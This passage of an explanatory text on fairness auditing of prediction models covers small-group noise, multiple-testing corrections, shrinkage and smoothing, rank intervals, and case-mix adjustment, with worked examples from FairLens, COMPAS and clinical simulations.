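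It gave the right answer in all 144 cases, including the fault-free ones. Roy and colleagues then broke its assumptions, with 48 runs for each test:

| Test | "Model at fault" | "Outcome records at fault" | "No material disparity" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both causes present | 21 | 27 | 0 |
| Model at fault, but the diagnostic checks the wrong columns | 0 | 12 | 36 |

When both causes were present, any single answer could identify at most one of them. Checking the wrong columns was worse. In 36 runs the audit reported no problem, and its output looked the same as for a sound model. In the other 12, the result would have led the auditor to look for mistakes in the records. Roy and colleagues recommend choosing the proxy columns before the audit and publishing the list with the result.

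The audit's test for gaps between groups can fail in the same way. It uses the equalised-odds difference, which is the larger of the gap in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates. Between age groups this averaged 0.113, but it was not statistically significant for any of the 16 diseases. A reader might conclude that age made no difference. However, the smallest age group contained only about 30 ill patients, and Roy and colleagues estimate the smallest gap that the test could reliably detect as

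2.8 × √(0.42 / ill patients in the smallest group)

which is 0.33 for 30 patients. Across attributes, the size of the gap had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the number of diseases in which it was significant. Dividing each gap by its detectable minimum raised the correlation to 0.78. The minimum is only a rough guide, though. For disability, the average gap of 0.095 was well below the estimated minimum of 0.17, yet it was significant for all 16 diseases.

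The same study shows how misleading a single seed can be. Roy and colleagues built a monitor that raises an alarm when the gap between insurance groups widens over time, and planted such a change in 48 runs. At their main setting it detected 40 of the changes and raised 27 false alarms, but the results differed greatly by seed:

| Seed | Changes detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 15 of 16 | 0 |
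| 23 | 9 of 16 | 0 |
| 37 | 16 of 16 | 27 |

A researcher who used only seed 11 would have reported an almost perfect monitor.

Another way to test a disparity function is to fix the fault it is meant to measure and check whether its value improves. Roy and colleagues adjusted the predicted risks separately for each insurance group to bring them closer to observed rates. Calibration error fell in 33 of 48 runs, but the equalised-odds difference fell in only 19. Adding a separate decision threshold for each group reduced the equalised-odds difference in all 48 runs and left calibration error unchanged.

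Roy and colleagues wrote the program that generated the patients, so the sizes of the gaps and the success rates apply only to that artificial population. They do not claim clinical validity, and they propose repeating the audit on readmissions and deaths in MIMIC-IV.

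## Small groups and uncertain ranks

Every disparity score is an estimate from a limited number of cases, and the estimates for small groups vary the most. Small groups therefore tend to appear at the extremes of a ranking, even when the model performs equally well on every group.

### Why small groups crowd the extremes

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time in each of ten separate groups, and the audit has 50 people from each. The observed accuracy of a group then varies around 0.80 with a standard error of

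√(0.80 × 0.20 / 50) = 0.057

The highest and lowest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution differ by 3.08 standard deviations on average, so the expected gap between the best and worst groups is 3.08 × 0.057 = 0.17. The auditor would typically see a worst group at about 0.71 and a best group at about 0.89, even though the groups don't actually differ. With 5,000 people per group, the expected gap would be 0.017. If one ranking included ten groups of each size, the small groups would usually rank both highest and lowest.

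Chance is about as likely to raise a group's accuracy as to lower it. A distance can't fall below zero, so when its true value is zero, chance can only make it worse. Take the Wasserstein distance between yes-or-no predictions and outcomes, |FP − FN| / n, in a group where false positives and false negatives each occur in 10% of cases. The true distance is zero because the two errors cancel. To find the expected distance in a sample, count each false positive as +1, each false negative as −1 and each correct prediction as 0. The average of these values is (FP − FN) / n. Each value has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the average has a standard deviation of √(0.2/n). A normal variable with mean zero has an average absolute size of √(2/π), or 0.80, standard deviations, which gives

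expected distance ≈ 0.80 × √(0.2/n)

This distance averages 0.08 for a group of 20 people and 0.008 for a group of 2,000. The smaller group looks ten times as badly served, so ranking groups by this distance pushes small ones only towards the worst end.

Distances over many diagnoses are even noisier because every code adds sampling error. Suppose a group has 200 recorded and 200 predicted diagnoses, drawn at random from the same 100 equally common codes. The expected total variation distance between the two sets is 0.39, and it falls to 0.04 with 20,000 of each. This is an extreme case because real predictions partly follow the records and so share some of their noise.

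### The FairLens audit of Doctor AI

In their 2020 preprint, Panigutti and colleagues ranked 432 groups of hospital patients by raw disparity score. The top four groups had 16, 34, 52 and 85 members. The first was Black men aged 15 to 25 on Medicaid, for whom Doctor AI predicted mood disorders much too often. Panigutti and colleagues report that one of the top three past diagnoses driving this excess was having given birth, which is hard to reconcile with a group of young men. Scores would vary widely among small groups even if the model treated all patients equally, but the preprint interprets the wide spread as a sign that rare patients might be treated unfairly.

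The 2021 article by Panigutti and colleagues handles size more carefully. It scores 340 groups and lists the worst in each of nine size ranges:

| Visits | Worst group | Size | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–50 | Asian women aged 25–45 on Medicaid | 23 | 1.00 |
| 50–100 | Women over 65 of "other" ethnicity on Medicare | 70 | 0.84 |
| 100–200 | Women over 65 of "other" ethnicity | 111 | 0.84 |
| 200–400 | Asian patients over 65 | 286 | 0.88 |
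| 400–800 | Asian patients | 657 | 0.83 |
| 800–1,500 | White men over 65 with "other" insurance | 1,082 | 0.86 |
| 1,500–3,000 | White men over 65 on Medicare | 2,783 | 0.86 |
| 3,000–5,000 | White men over 65 | 3,894 | 0.86 |
| Over 5,000 | White patients over 65 on Medicare | 5,679 | 0.86 |

None of the preprint's top four groups appears here, although both versions audited Doctor AI on MIMIC-IV. Chance may not fully explain the difference, because the test patients were different (9,662 in the preprint and 8,739 in the article) and other details of the method may have changed.

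For each group size, the researchers also drew 1,000 random samples from the audit data, ignoring demographics, and scored each sample. The middle 50% and 95% of these scores form two bands around the median. All nine groups in the table are above the wider band, which means each scored worse than nearly all random samples of its size.

The bands correct for both effects of group size. They are wider for small groups and move upwards where small samples produce larger distances, because the random samples have the same upward bias as the groups.

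They don't correct for the number of groups. The article marks groups above the 95th percentile, and 5% of 340 is 17, so about 17 groups would pass that line by chance even if demographics made no difference. (If the line is instead the upper edge of a central 95% band, the expected number is 8 or 9.)

Listing only the worst group in each range makes a mark even less informative. If the 340 groups were independent and evenly spread over the nine ranges, each range would have about 38. The chance that the worst of 38 passes the 95th percentile is 1 − 0.95³⁸, or 86%. The worst group would pass in all nine ranges about a quarter of the time, but only about 1% of the time if the line were at the 97.5th percentile, so it matters which percentile the researchers used.

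The groups overlap, though, so they are not independent. The nine in the table come from only three separate sets of patients: Asian patients, women over 65 of "other" ethnicity, and white patients over 65. The expected number of false marks is still 17, but the overlap makes the actual number much less predictable, because one unlucky set of patients raises the score of every group that contains them.

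Group sizes count visits rather than patients, and the patients in the data averaged 3.76 admissions each. If the model is wrong about a patient once, it may well be wrong again, so 23 visits can contain much less information than 23 visits by different patients would. Suppose each patient contributes an average of 2.76 visits, leaving out the first admission, and errors on the same patient's visits have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of an average is then 1 + 1.76 × 0.5 = 1.88 times as large as for independent visits, and the band should be 37% wider. The auditor can allow for this correlation by resampling whole patients with all their visits.

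The evidence about the 23 visits at the top of the table is weak, but the evidence that Doctor AI does worse for older patients is still fairly good, because it includes groups of several thousand visits, where chance has little effect.

### How much of the spread is real

Lum and colleagues show how to estimate the true differences between groups from the observed ones. On average,

observed variance between groups = true variance + average sampling variance

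For a rate such as accuracy, a group of size n with result Y has a sampling variance of about Y(1 − Y)/n. For the ten groups of 50, that is 0.0032. If their observed accuracies had a variance of 0.0048, subtracting 0.0032 would leave 0.0016, so the true accuracies would have a standard deviation of about 0.04. If the difference is negative, the auditor sets it to zero.

An auditor who also wants a margin of error would normally use the bootstrap, which draws new samples with replacement from each group's data and repeats the calculation on each. However, every bootstrap sample contains the noise of the original sample plus the noise of the resampling. For a group with true rate μ, the variance of a resampled result is

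2μ(1 − μ)/n − μ(1 − μ)/n²

For a group of 50 with an accuracy of 0.80, the total variance of a bootstrapped accuracy is 0.0063, nearly twice the original sampling variance of 0.0032, because resampling adds more noise. Subtracting the sampling variance once therefore leaves about half of the noise. The double-corrected estimator subtracts both the original sampling variance and the variance added by resampling from each bootstrap estimate.

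Lum and colleagues tested this on simulated audits of 5,000 people in 100 groups. The table shows how often a 95% interval contained the true variance:

| True performance | Group sizes | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | All 50 | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal | 10 to 90 | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal | All 50 | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | 10 to 90 | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

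They also trained a model on the Adult income data and compared its true positive rates by race and by age. The uncorrected intervals indicated real differences for both attributes, while the double-corrected intervals included zero. The smallest age group, people over 85, made up about 0.1% of the test data, or roughly 15 people.

The double-corrected estimator gives one figure for the whole model, so it can't rank groups. But an auditor needs the true variance to adjust each group's score.

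### Borrowing from other groups

Shrinkage moves each group's result towards the overall result, and moves small groups furthest:

adjusted gap = observed gap × true variance / (true variance + sampling variance)

An extreme result is more likely to be due to chance in a small group than in a large one, so shrinkage pulls a small group's accuracy more strongly toward the overall accuracy. If the overall accuracy is 0.80 and the variance of true accuracy across groups is 0.0016, a group of 20 keeps 17% of its observed gap from the overall accuracy, and a group of 5,000 keeps 98%.

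Simple shrinkage pulls every group towards the same value. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) instead predict each group's result from its attributes. This helps because combining attributes quickly produces small groups. Of the 5,000 patients in their diabetes data, 2,689 were women and 620 were women over 80, but only six were Hispanic women over 80. Nearly half of the 32 groups formed from gender, age and ethnicity had fewer than 25 patients.

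In the simplest version of such a model, each attribute adds a fixed amount. If the overall false negative rate is 0.20, and being a woman adds 0.02, being over 80 adds 0.05 and being Hispanic adds 0.04, the predicted rate for Hispanic women over 80 is 0.31. That prediction uses data from thousands of patients, while the observed rate depends only on those of the six who were ill. Herlihy and colleagues found that their model's estimates were considerably more accurate than rates calculated separately for each group, especially for small groups, and at least as good as those from simple shrinkage.

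A model that estimates a separate effect for each attribute can miss a fault that occurs only in a particular combination of attributes. Herlihy and colleagues test whether the model fits the data, which can reveal such a fault, but six patients provide little evidence either way.

In *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025) propose cross-prior smoothing, which adds λ imaginary people to a group's confusion matrix, divided among the four cells in the same proportions as in a reference group, usually everyone else. The auditor then calculates any measure from the new counts, first rescaling them to the group's original size if the measure depends on group size.

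Suppose the scan audit has a new group of 20 people with 1 true positive, 3 false negatives, 1 false positive and 15 true negatives. Groups A, B and C together have 24% true positives, 6% false negatives, 9% false positives and 61% true negatives. With λ = 10, the counts become 3.4, 3.6, 1.9 and 21.1. The false negative rate falls from 0.75 to 0.51, and F1 rises from 0.33 to 0.55.

Smoothing also gives a value to scores that would otherwise be undefined. With ten people there are 286 possible confusion matrices, and the true positive rate is undefined for 11 of them. F1 is undefined for 66 if the auditor calculates it from precision and recall, but for only one if the auditor uses 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). In group D, where nobody was ill and the model flagged nobody, smoothing gives an F1 of 0.76. This is exactly the value for A, B and C together, so it is not evidence about D.

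Briscoe and colleagues tested the method on COMPAS and census income data by repeatedly drawing samples of 5 to 150 people from larger groups. For all 15 measures, the smoothed score was closer on average to the full group's score than the unsmoothed score was. They found that values of λ from 5 to 20 worked well, and they recommend a reference group of at least 100 people.

Pulling a small group's score toward that of the other groups can also hide a real disparity. In the paper's COMPAS figures, accuracy was 0.62 for Black defendants and 0.70 for everyone else. The paper shows that the other groups' confusion matrix is a better guess for Black defendants than a matrix with four equal cells, but that guess assumes there is no disparity. With very few Black defendants in the audit, the smoothed score would be close to 0.70.

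### Tests for individual groups

The MATCH test, also from Briscoe and colleagues, gives the probability that a group of a given size would score as low as observed if its true performance equalled the reference group's. If the model is right for 13 people in a group of 20 and the reference accuracy is 0.80, the binomial probability of 13 or fewer correct is 0.087. For 130 out of 200, the probability is below one in 100,000, although the observed accuracy is the same. The test treats the reference accuracy as known exactly, so the reference group has to be large.

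Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, deal with many groups at once. Their flagging procedure looks for groups whose average error exceeds a target by more than a chosen tolerance:

1. Draw bootstrap samples from the whole dataset and recalculate every group's gap in each one.
2. Estimate each group's standard error from how much its gap varies.
3. Convert the gap, minus the tolerance, into a p-value with the normal distribution.
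4. Apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest, find the last one that is no larger than its position times α/m, and flag that group and all those before it.

Suppose α is 10% and five groups have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.30. The limits are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10, so the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure flags the first four groups. The Bonferroni correction, which compares every p-value with 0.02, would flag only two. Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false flag, while Benjamini–Hochberg limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false. Limiting that share is reasonable here because a false flag mostly takes up some of an expert's time.

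In large samples, the guarantee holds for groups that don't overlap, and also for overlapping groups if each person's result is either 0 or 1. Cherian and Candès prove this for a target known in advance, and expect it to hold more widely. The method therefore suits error rates in an audit like FairLens. It works only for measures that are averages over people, so it doesn't apply directly to the Wasserstein distance.

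The FairLens samples can't replace these p-values without more computing. With 1,000 samples, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001. For any group to pass Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% among 340 groups, at least four would have to score worse than all 1,000 of their random samples.

Cherian and Candès applied the procedure to 6,781 defendants scored by COMPAS. They looked for groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average, while limiting false discoveries to 10%. The procedure flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25. For Black defendants, it found the excess mainly among the younger ones.

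Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, replace the bootstrap with a faster calculation. They give every person a weight and choose the weights that are as equal as possible while making the group's weighted result match the hypothesis. The more uneven the weights have to be, the stronger the evidence against the hypothesis. For the group with 13 of 20 correct, an accuracy of 0.80 requires the 13 correct cases to carry 80% of the group's weight instead of 65%. The test statistic is

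−2 × [13 × ln(0.80/0.65) + 7 × ln(0.20/0.35)] = 2.44

Comparing this statistic with a chi-squared distribution gives a one-sided p-value of 0.059. The exact binomial p-value is 0.087, so the approximation overstates the evidence in a group this small.

In simulations with 8,000 cases in ten groups, the new method's 95% regions contained the true values 95.1% of the time, compared with 92.8% for the bootstrap. On a set of simulations with 4,000 cases, a simplified version took about 2 seconds and the bootstrap took 50 minutes. The comparison used the simpler of the two bootstrap methods from Cherian and Candès, who recommend the other one for small groups. The new method's guarantee for flagging covers only groups that don't overlap, so it doesn't apply to most audits of combined attributes.

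The two papers also use "certify" differently. Cherian and Candès certify a group only if the data show that its gap is within the tolerance. Tang and colleagues certify a model as fair if there is no statistically significant gap, which is more likely with less data. Under that rule, the group with 13 of 20 correct would pass if tested alone, with a two-sided p-value of 0.12.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025), by a team that includes two of the FairLens researchers, uses a different test for small groups. The procedure counts favourable and unfavourable decisions inside and outside the group, and applies a standard normal test if all four counts are at least 30. Otherwise, it uses a Bayesian method that starts by treating all rates as equally plausible, updates that assumption with the counts, and simulates the gap between the group and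 everyone else. It flags the group if the middle 95% of simulated gaps excludes zero. The paper develops the test for gaps in decision rates and shows that the large-sample part extends to other measures.

For the group of 20 with 7 errors, the Bayesian test gives an interval of 0.18 to 0.57 for the error rate. The interval includes 0.20, the error rate elsewhere, so the test doesn't flag the group. The test starts by treating all error rates as equally plausible, which pulls estimates for small groups towards one half. A small group with few errors therefore gets an estimate slightly above its observed error rate.

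### From intervals to scores

A flag has only two values, so it can't rank groups that share the same value. *Significant excess*, a measure from *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), scores each group by the distance from zero to the nearest end of the interval for its gap, or 0 if the interval includes zero. If a group's accuracy is 8 points too low, with an interval from 4 to 12 points, its significant excess is 4 points.

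The definition ignores the sign of the gap, so a group that does unusually well also gets a positive score. An auditor looking for badly served groups should set those scores to 0. The intervals are also not adjusted for the number of groups. Among 340 groups with no real gaps, about 17 would have a positive excess, about half of them in the harmful direction.

Cherian and Candès offer lower bounds that do allow for this. In each bootstrap sample, they adjust every group's deviation for group size and find the largest. They then use the 95th percentile of these maxima to set the margin for every group. In large samples, there is a 95% chance that all the bounds are correct at once. Auditors can rank groups by these bounds, although the bounds for small groups are often too low to be useful.

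The corrections therefore differ in whether they can produce a ranking:

| Method | Result | Can it rank groups? |
|---|---|---|
| FairLens bands | Mark for groups above the band | No, only a flag |
| Double-corrected variance | One figure per model | No |
| Shrinkage and structured regression | Adjusted score per group | Yes |
| Cross-prior smoothing | Adjusted score per group | Yes |
| MATCH | Probability per group | Only by strength of evidence |
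| Flagging (Cherian and Candès; Tang and colleagues) | Flag per group | No, though the p-values rank evidence |
| Size-adaptive test | Flag and interval per group | Not from the flag alone |
| Significant excess | Score per group | Yes, with many ties at 0 |
| Simultaneous lower bounds | Bound per group | Yes |

Ranking by strength of evidence is different from ranking by how badly the model serves a group. Here are four groups that don't overlap, compared with an overall accuracy of 0.80. Shrinkage uses the true variance of 0.0016 from before, and significant excess uses the size-adaptive intervals:

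| Group size | Accuracy | Shortfall | MATCH probability | Significant excess | Shrunken shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.087 | 0 | 0.025 |
| 50 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.031 | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.08 | below 0.0001 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
| 5,000 | 0.77 | 0.03 | below 0.000001 | 0.018 | 0.029 |

Ranking by raw shortfall puts the group of 20 first, and ranking by MATCH probability exactly reverses the order. The largest group has the strongest evidence of a shortfall, but the shortfall is only 3 points. The group of 500 comes first under both significant excess and shrinkage, and it seems the most sensible place for an auditor to start. The group of 50 comes second under shrinkage because its best estimate is worse, while the group of 5,000 comes second under significant excess because more of its shortfall is certain.

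If the auditor has to choose one score, shrinkage is probably better for deciding what to inspect, because it uses the best estimate for each group. Significant excess is better for supporting an accusation that someone will have to defend, but it does little to rank very small groups. The 32 German Credit groups in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* averaged about 16 people in the training half, and almost none had a statistically significant gap.

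### Confidence intervals for ranks

Statisticians who study league tables of schools and hospitals face the same problem, and often attach an interval to each rank. One method compares every pair of groups:

1. Test the difference between each pair, with a correction for the number of pairs.
2. For each group, count the groups that are significantly worse and those that are significantly better.
3. With rank 1 as the worst, the group's best-supported range runs from 1 plus the number significantly worse to the total number of groups minus the number significantly better.

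The four groups in the last table form six pairs, so with a Bonferroni correction at the 5% level, a difference has to exceed 2.64 standard errors to be significant. The clearest difference, between the groups of 500 and 5,000, is 0.05 with a standard error of 0.021, or 2.39 standard errors. No pair differs significantly, so every group's rank interval runs from 1 to 4. The data show that the two large groups fall below 0.80, but they don't establish which of the four is worst.

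Ranks can be certain when all the groups are large. In the scan example, groups A, C and B have accuracies of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, with 1,000 people each. Every pair differs by more than 2.39 standard errors, the threshold after correcting for three comparisons, so the order is clear. With the same accuracies but only 100 people per group, no pair would reach that threshold, and each group could have any rank.

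Resampling the data, ranking the groups each time and reporting the range of ranks tends to understate the uncertainty when groups are nearly equal. A group that was worst by chance in the original data will often rank near the worst again, because each new sample is drawn from that same data. As in the variance calculation, the bootstrap treats the original sample's noise as real.

When groups overlap, the auditor should resample people from the whole dataset and recalculate every group's score from the same resample, so that each person affects every group they belong to. Treating overlapping groups as independent gives the wrong margin of error for the difference between their scores. For example, when all women are compared with women over 65, the older women count toward both scores.

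An auditor who doesn't need a full ranking can calculate the probability that each group's true shortfall exceeds a level that matters. With the shrinkage model above, the probability of a shortfall over 5 points is 25% for the group of 20, 38% for the group of 50, 85% for the group of 500 and below 0.1% for the group of 5,000. These probabilities also rank the groups and show how uncertain each rank is. They depend on the assumption that true accuracies follow a normal distribution around 0.80.

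### The cost of caution

All of these corrections make it harder to detect a real fault in a small group. Suppose the model's true accuracy in a group of 50 is 0.68, against 0.80 overall. In a single test at the 5% level, the model must make at least 16 errors in the group before the auditor can flag it, which has about a 55% chance of happening. With a Bonferroni correction for 340 groups, the threshold rises to 22 errors, and the chance of detecting the fault falls to about 5%.

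Some groups are too small for any result to count as evidence. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that when 90% of all people get an unfavourable decision, their test cannot flag a group of fewer than 35 members as disadvantaged, even if every member gets one. In a group of 34, the probability of this happening by chance is 0.9³⁴, or 2.8%, which is above the 2.5% the test allows in each direction.

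The error also matters when developers act on the result. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* presents a training method that mostly penalises gaps large enough to stand out from noise. This avoids distorting the model to remove gaps due to chance, but as the paper acknowledges, it also leaves a real gap in a small group uncorrected.

Lum and colleagues warn that removing small groups from an audit can further marginalise people who are already marginalised, and merging these groups into an "other" category can combine people for whom the model works very differently. If inspecting a group takes little effort, the auditor can accept a false discovery rate of 20% or 30% when choosing groups to inspect, but require stronger evidence before publishing a finding.

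Only more data reduces both kinds of mistake. An auditor who tests one group at the 5% level needs about 29 ill people in it to have an 80% chance of detecting a false negative rate of 0.40 where the usual rate is 0.20. A Bonferroni correction for 340 groups raises that number to about 87. If a tenth of the group is ill, the auditor then needs records for about 870 people.

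## Groups with different case mixes

Even when the auditor has ruled out chance, a group may rank near the bottom because of its case mix, meaning its make-up in features and outcomes. Some groups contain more cases that are hard to predict, so the model may score badly for a group while predicting as well as the data allow. In the FairLens audit, for example, Doctor AI scored badly for patients over 65. The ranking alone doesn't show whether the model handles older patients poorly or whether their next diagnoses are hard for anyone to predict.

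### The best possible model still scores unequally

Take two groups of 1,000 people and a model whose predicted risks are exactly right in both:

| | Clear-cut group | Borderline group |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risks | 500 people at 5%, 500 at 95% | 500 people at 40%, 500 at 60% |
| People who are ill | 500 | 500 |
| Errors at a 50% threshold | 50 | 400 |
| Accuracy, F1 and true positive rate | 0.95 | 0.60 |
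| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.60 |

The base rates are equal, so they can't explain the gap, and the model can't do better. Of the 500 borderline people with a 60% risk, 300 are ill, and nothing in the data distinguishes them from the other 200. Calling all 500 ill produces 200 errors, the fewest possible. A developer could equalise the accuracies only by making the model worse for the clear-cut group.

When every predicted risk is correct, the AUROC depends only on the base rate π and on D, the average gap between the risks of two randomly chosen members of the group:

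AUROC = 1/2 + D / (4π(1−π))

Here D is 0.45 in the clear-cut group and 0.10 in the borderline group.

Economists call this problem infra-marginality. If the percentages were chances of repaying a loan and a bank lent to everybody above 50%, the repayment rate would be 95% in the first group but only 60% in the second. An outcome test for discrimination compares these rates, and would suggest that the bank holds the first group to a stricter standard, although the threshold is the same for both groups. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, studied 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that the outcome test can mislead in practice too. They propose estimating each group's risk distribution and decision threshold together. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact*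 (2018) objects that the answer then depends partly on the analyst's prior assumptions.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) concludes that differences in error rates between groups reflect the shapes of the groups' risk distributions more than the quality of the decisions.

### Four ways in which groups differ

Pfohl and colleagues work out which differences in performance to expect from how the data arise. In prognosis, the features usually help cause the outcome, as high cholesterol helps cause a later heart attack. In diagnosis, the outcome usually causes the features, as a heart attack causes chest pain. Groups can differ in two basic ways in each case:

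| Shift | What differs between groups | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The features | The risk for people with the same features | One group is older, but people of the same age have the same risk |
| Outcome shift | The risk for people with the same features | The features | One group breathes polluted air, which nobody recorded |
| Label shift | How common the disease is | How the disease shows itself | Pneumonia is more common in one group but causes the same fever |
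| Presentation shift | How the disease shows itself | How common the disease is | Heart attacks cause chest pain less often in one group |

Real groups often differ in more than one of these ways. Even the best possible model doesn't guarantee equal scores under any of the four shifts, but an auditor can sometimes make the gap disappear by comparing people who are alike in some respect. The next table shows what the auditor has to hold constant:

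| | Model that ignores group membership | Best possible model that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Features | Features or predicted risk |
| Label shift | Outcome | Predicted risk |
| Outcome or presentation shift | None of the three is enough | Predicted risk |

Under label shift, a model that ignores group membership has the same true positive rate, false positive rate and AUROC in every group without any adjustment, because these measures already handle ill and healthy people separately. Its accuracy and F1 still vary with the base rate.

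Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, reaches a similar result for models that move between clinics. If only the distribution of the causes changes, a well-calibrated prognostic model stays calibrated but its AUROC changes, while a diagnostic model keeps its AUROC but loses its calibration. In one simulation of a screening programme, a general practice and a hospital, the parameters imply AUROCs of 0.70, 0.65 and 0.61 respectively for a perfect prognostic model. In both the practice and the hospital, a third of patients have the outcome, but the hospital's patients have more similar risks, so they are harder to tell apart. The diagnostic model's AUROC is 0.76 in all three settings, although the share of people with the disease rises from 20% to 50%.

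Van Amsterdam also checked the theory against 1,170 published validations of 342 heart-disease models. Changes in AUROC between the original study and the validation varied about 8.2 times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, with a 95% interval from 3.4 to 15.1. This supports the theory, but only 16 of the validations tested diagnostic models. Van Amsterdam warns that treating every diagnostic model as one that predicts causes from effects may be too crude, since many use risk factors such as age.

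### Why equal performance is an unreliable sign

Pfohl and colleagues simulated each type of shift with 50,000 training cases and 20,000 test cases. In the covariate-shift simulation, the same formula converts a single feature into a risk in both groups, but the feature averages −2 in the first group and 0 in the second, so risks in the second group are closer to 50%. Even the best possible model would have an accuracy of about 0.72 in the first group and 0.60 in the second, a gap of 12 percentage points.

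The label-shift simulation shows the opposite problem, in which a model with equal error rates makes more mistakes. Half of one group and a tenth of the other have the outcome, and the feature is distributed in the same way among people with the same outcome. These are the results that the simulation's parameters imply for the best model with and without group membership, at a threshold of 50%:

| | Half are ill | A tenth are ill |
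|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, ignoring group | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| True positive rate, using group | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Accuracy, ignoring group | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy, using group | 0.84 | 0.93 |

Using group membership makes the model more accurate for both groups but opens a 38-point gap between their true positive rates. An auditor who looked only at that gap would prefer the model that makes more mistakes in each group. However, the model does miss more ill people in the second group when it uses group membership. If missed cases do more harm than false alarms, the hospital should lower the threshold for everybody.

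In the experiments, giving the model group membership improved its predictions under every shift except covariate shift, where group membership adds no information beyond the features. It also made no difference when the groups' features hardly overlapped, because the model could infer the group from the features. Sensitivity and specificity often moved in opposite directions, while net benefit improved. Holding features, outcome or predicted risk constant removed the performance gaps between groups mostly where the theory predicted.

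Pfohl and colleagues then used Californian census records from 2013 to 2018 for two prediction tasks across six racial and ethnic groups. The first task was to predict who earned more than $50,000, using records of about 950,000 people. The share earning more than that ranged from 20% of Hispanic people to 50% of white people. The second task was to predict who had public health insurance among about 729,000 people on low incomes. The share with public insurance ranged from 29% of Asian people to 51% of Black people.

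For the income model, differences in features explained much of the gap in performance, and adding race and ethnicity as inputs helped only a little. For the insurance model, a gap generally remained between people with the same features, and adding race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group. Retraining with these inputs, or finding out which other factors they are proxies for, therefore looks more promising for the insurance model. The true causal structure of both datasets is unknown, so the results can only suggest which kind of shift is present.

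### Weighted evaluation step by step

A weighted evaluation compares groups as if they had the same case mix:

1. Choose what to hold constant: features, outcome or predicted risk.
2. Estimate how common each value is in each group. With one or two categories, the auditor can count. With many features, the auditor trains a second model to predict which group a person belongs to.
3. Weight the people in each group so that all the groups have the same mix.
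4. Recompute the disparity score with these weights.
5. Compare the new ranking with the old one.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) compares two groups using a shared mix that favours cases common in both. If a type of case makes up a share p of the first group and q of the second, each case of that type gets a weight of q/(p+q) in the first group and p/(p+q) in the second. Cases that never occur in the other group get zero weight.

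Suppose a hospital has 1,000 younger and 1,000 older patients, and some have clear symptoms while others have vague ones:

| | Younger patients | Older patients |
|---|---|---|
| Clear symptoms | 800, accuracy 0.95 | 200, accuracy 0.97 |
| Vague symptoms | 200, accuracy 0.65 | 800, accuracy 0.70 |
| Unadjusted accuracy | 0.890 | 0.754 |
| Weight for clear symptoms | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Weight for vague symptoms | 0.8 | 0.2 |
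| Weighted patients of each type | 160 and 160 | 160 and 160 |
| Adjusted accuracy | 0.800 | 0.835 |

The adjustment changes the worst-ranked group from older patients to younger patients. The model is more accurate for older patients than for younger patients with either kind of symptom, but far more of the older patients have vague symptoms, on which the model is less accurate.

Cai and colleagues use the same numbers to split the gap into three parts. Moving from the younger patients' mix to the shared one lowers accuracy by 9.0 points, switching from younger to older patients within the shared mix raises it by 3.5, and moving from the shared mix to the older patients' mix lowers it by 8.1. Together, these changes lower accuracy by 13.6 points, which is the original gap.

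Pfohl and colleagues handle audits with many groups by taking one group at a time. They weight the whole population to match the group's mix, then subtract the weighted population's score from the group's actual score. The whole population has an accuracy of 0.743 when weighted to match the older patients, so older patients do 1.1 points better than expected. Younger patients do 1.1 points worse than expected. This method avoids extreme weights but, like any comparison with the total population, it shrinks the gap for large groups, such as white people, who were 43% of the income data.

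Using the same fixed mix for every group would avoid that problem, but it can give a few people a lot of influence. If only 5 patients in a group of 500 had clear symptoms, a half-and-half mix would give those 5 half the total weight, and the adjusted score would be about as uncertain as a score from 20 patients.

### What to hold constant

Holding the outcome constant gives every group the same base rate. In the scan example, 30% of all patients are ill. At that base rate, accuracy is 0.80 in group A, 0.81 in B and 0.85 in C, so B falls from best to second. Each group's error rates among ill patients and among healthy patients don't change. This adjustment suits an auditor who wants to know whether ill people fare equally well in every group, and whether healthy people do.

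Comparing people with the same predicted risk tests calibration within groups. If, among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, 20% of the younger ones are ill but 30% of the older ones are, the model underestimates risk for those older patients. The clear-cut and borderline groups would pass this test, since their predicted risks are exactly right.

Choosing the features is hardest because the auditor has to decide which ones are a fair basis for comparison. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* treats a comparison of similarly qualified applicants as the ideal. Omitting a qualification may make the auditor see discrimination where there is none, while including a feature that differs by race but isn't a qualification, such as neighbourhood, may hide real discrimination.

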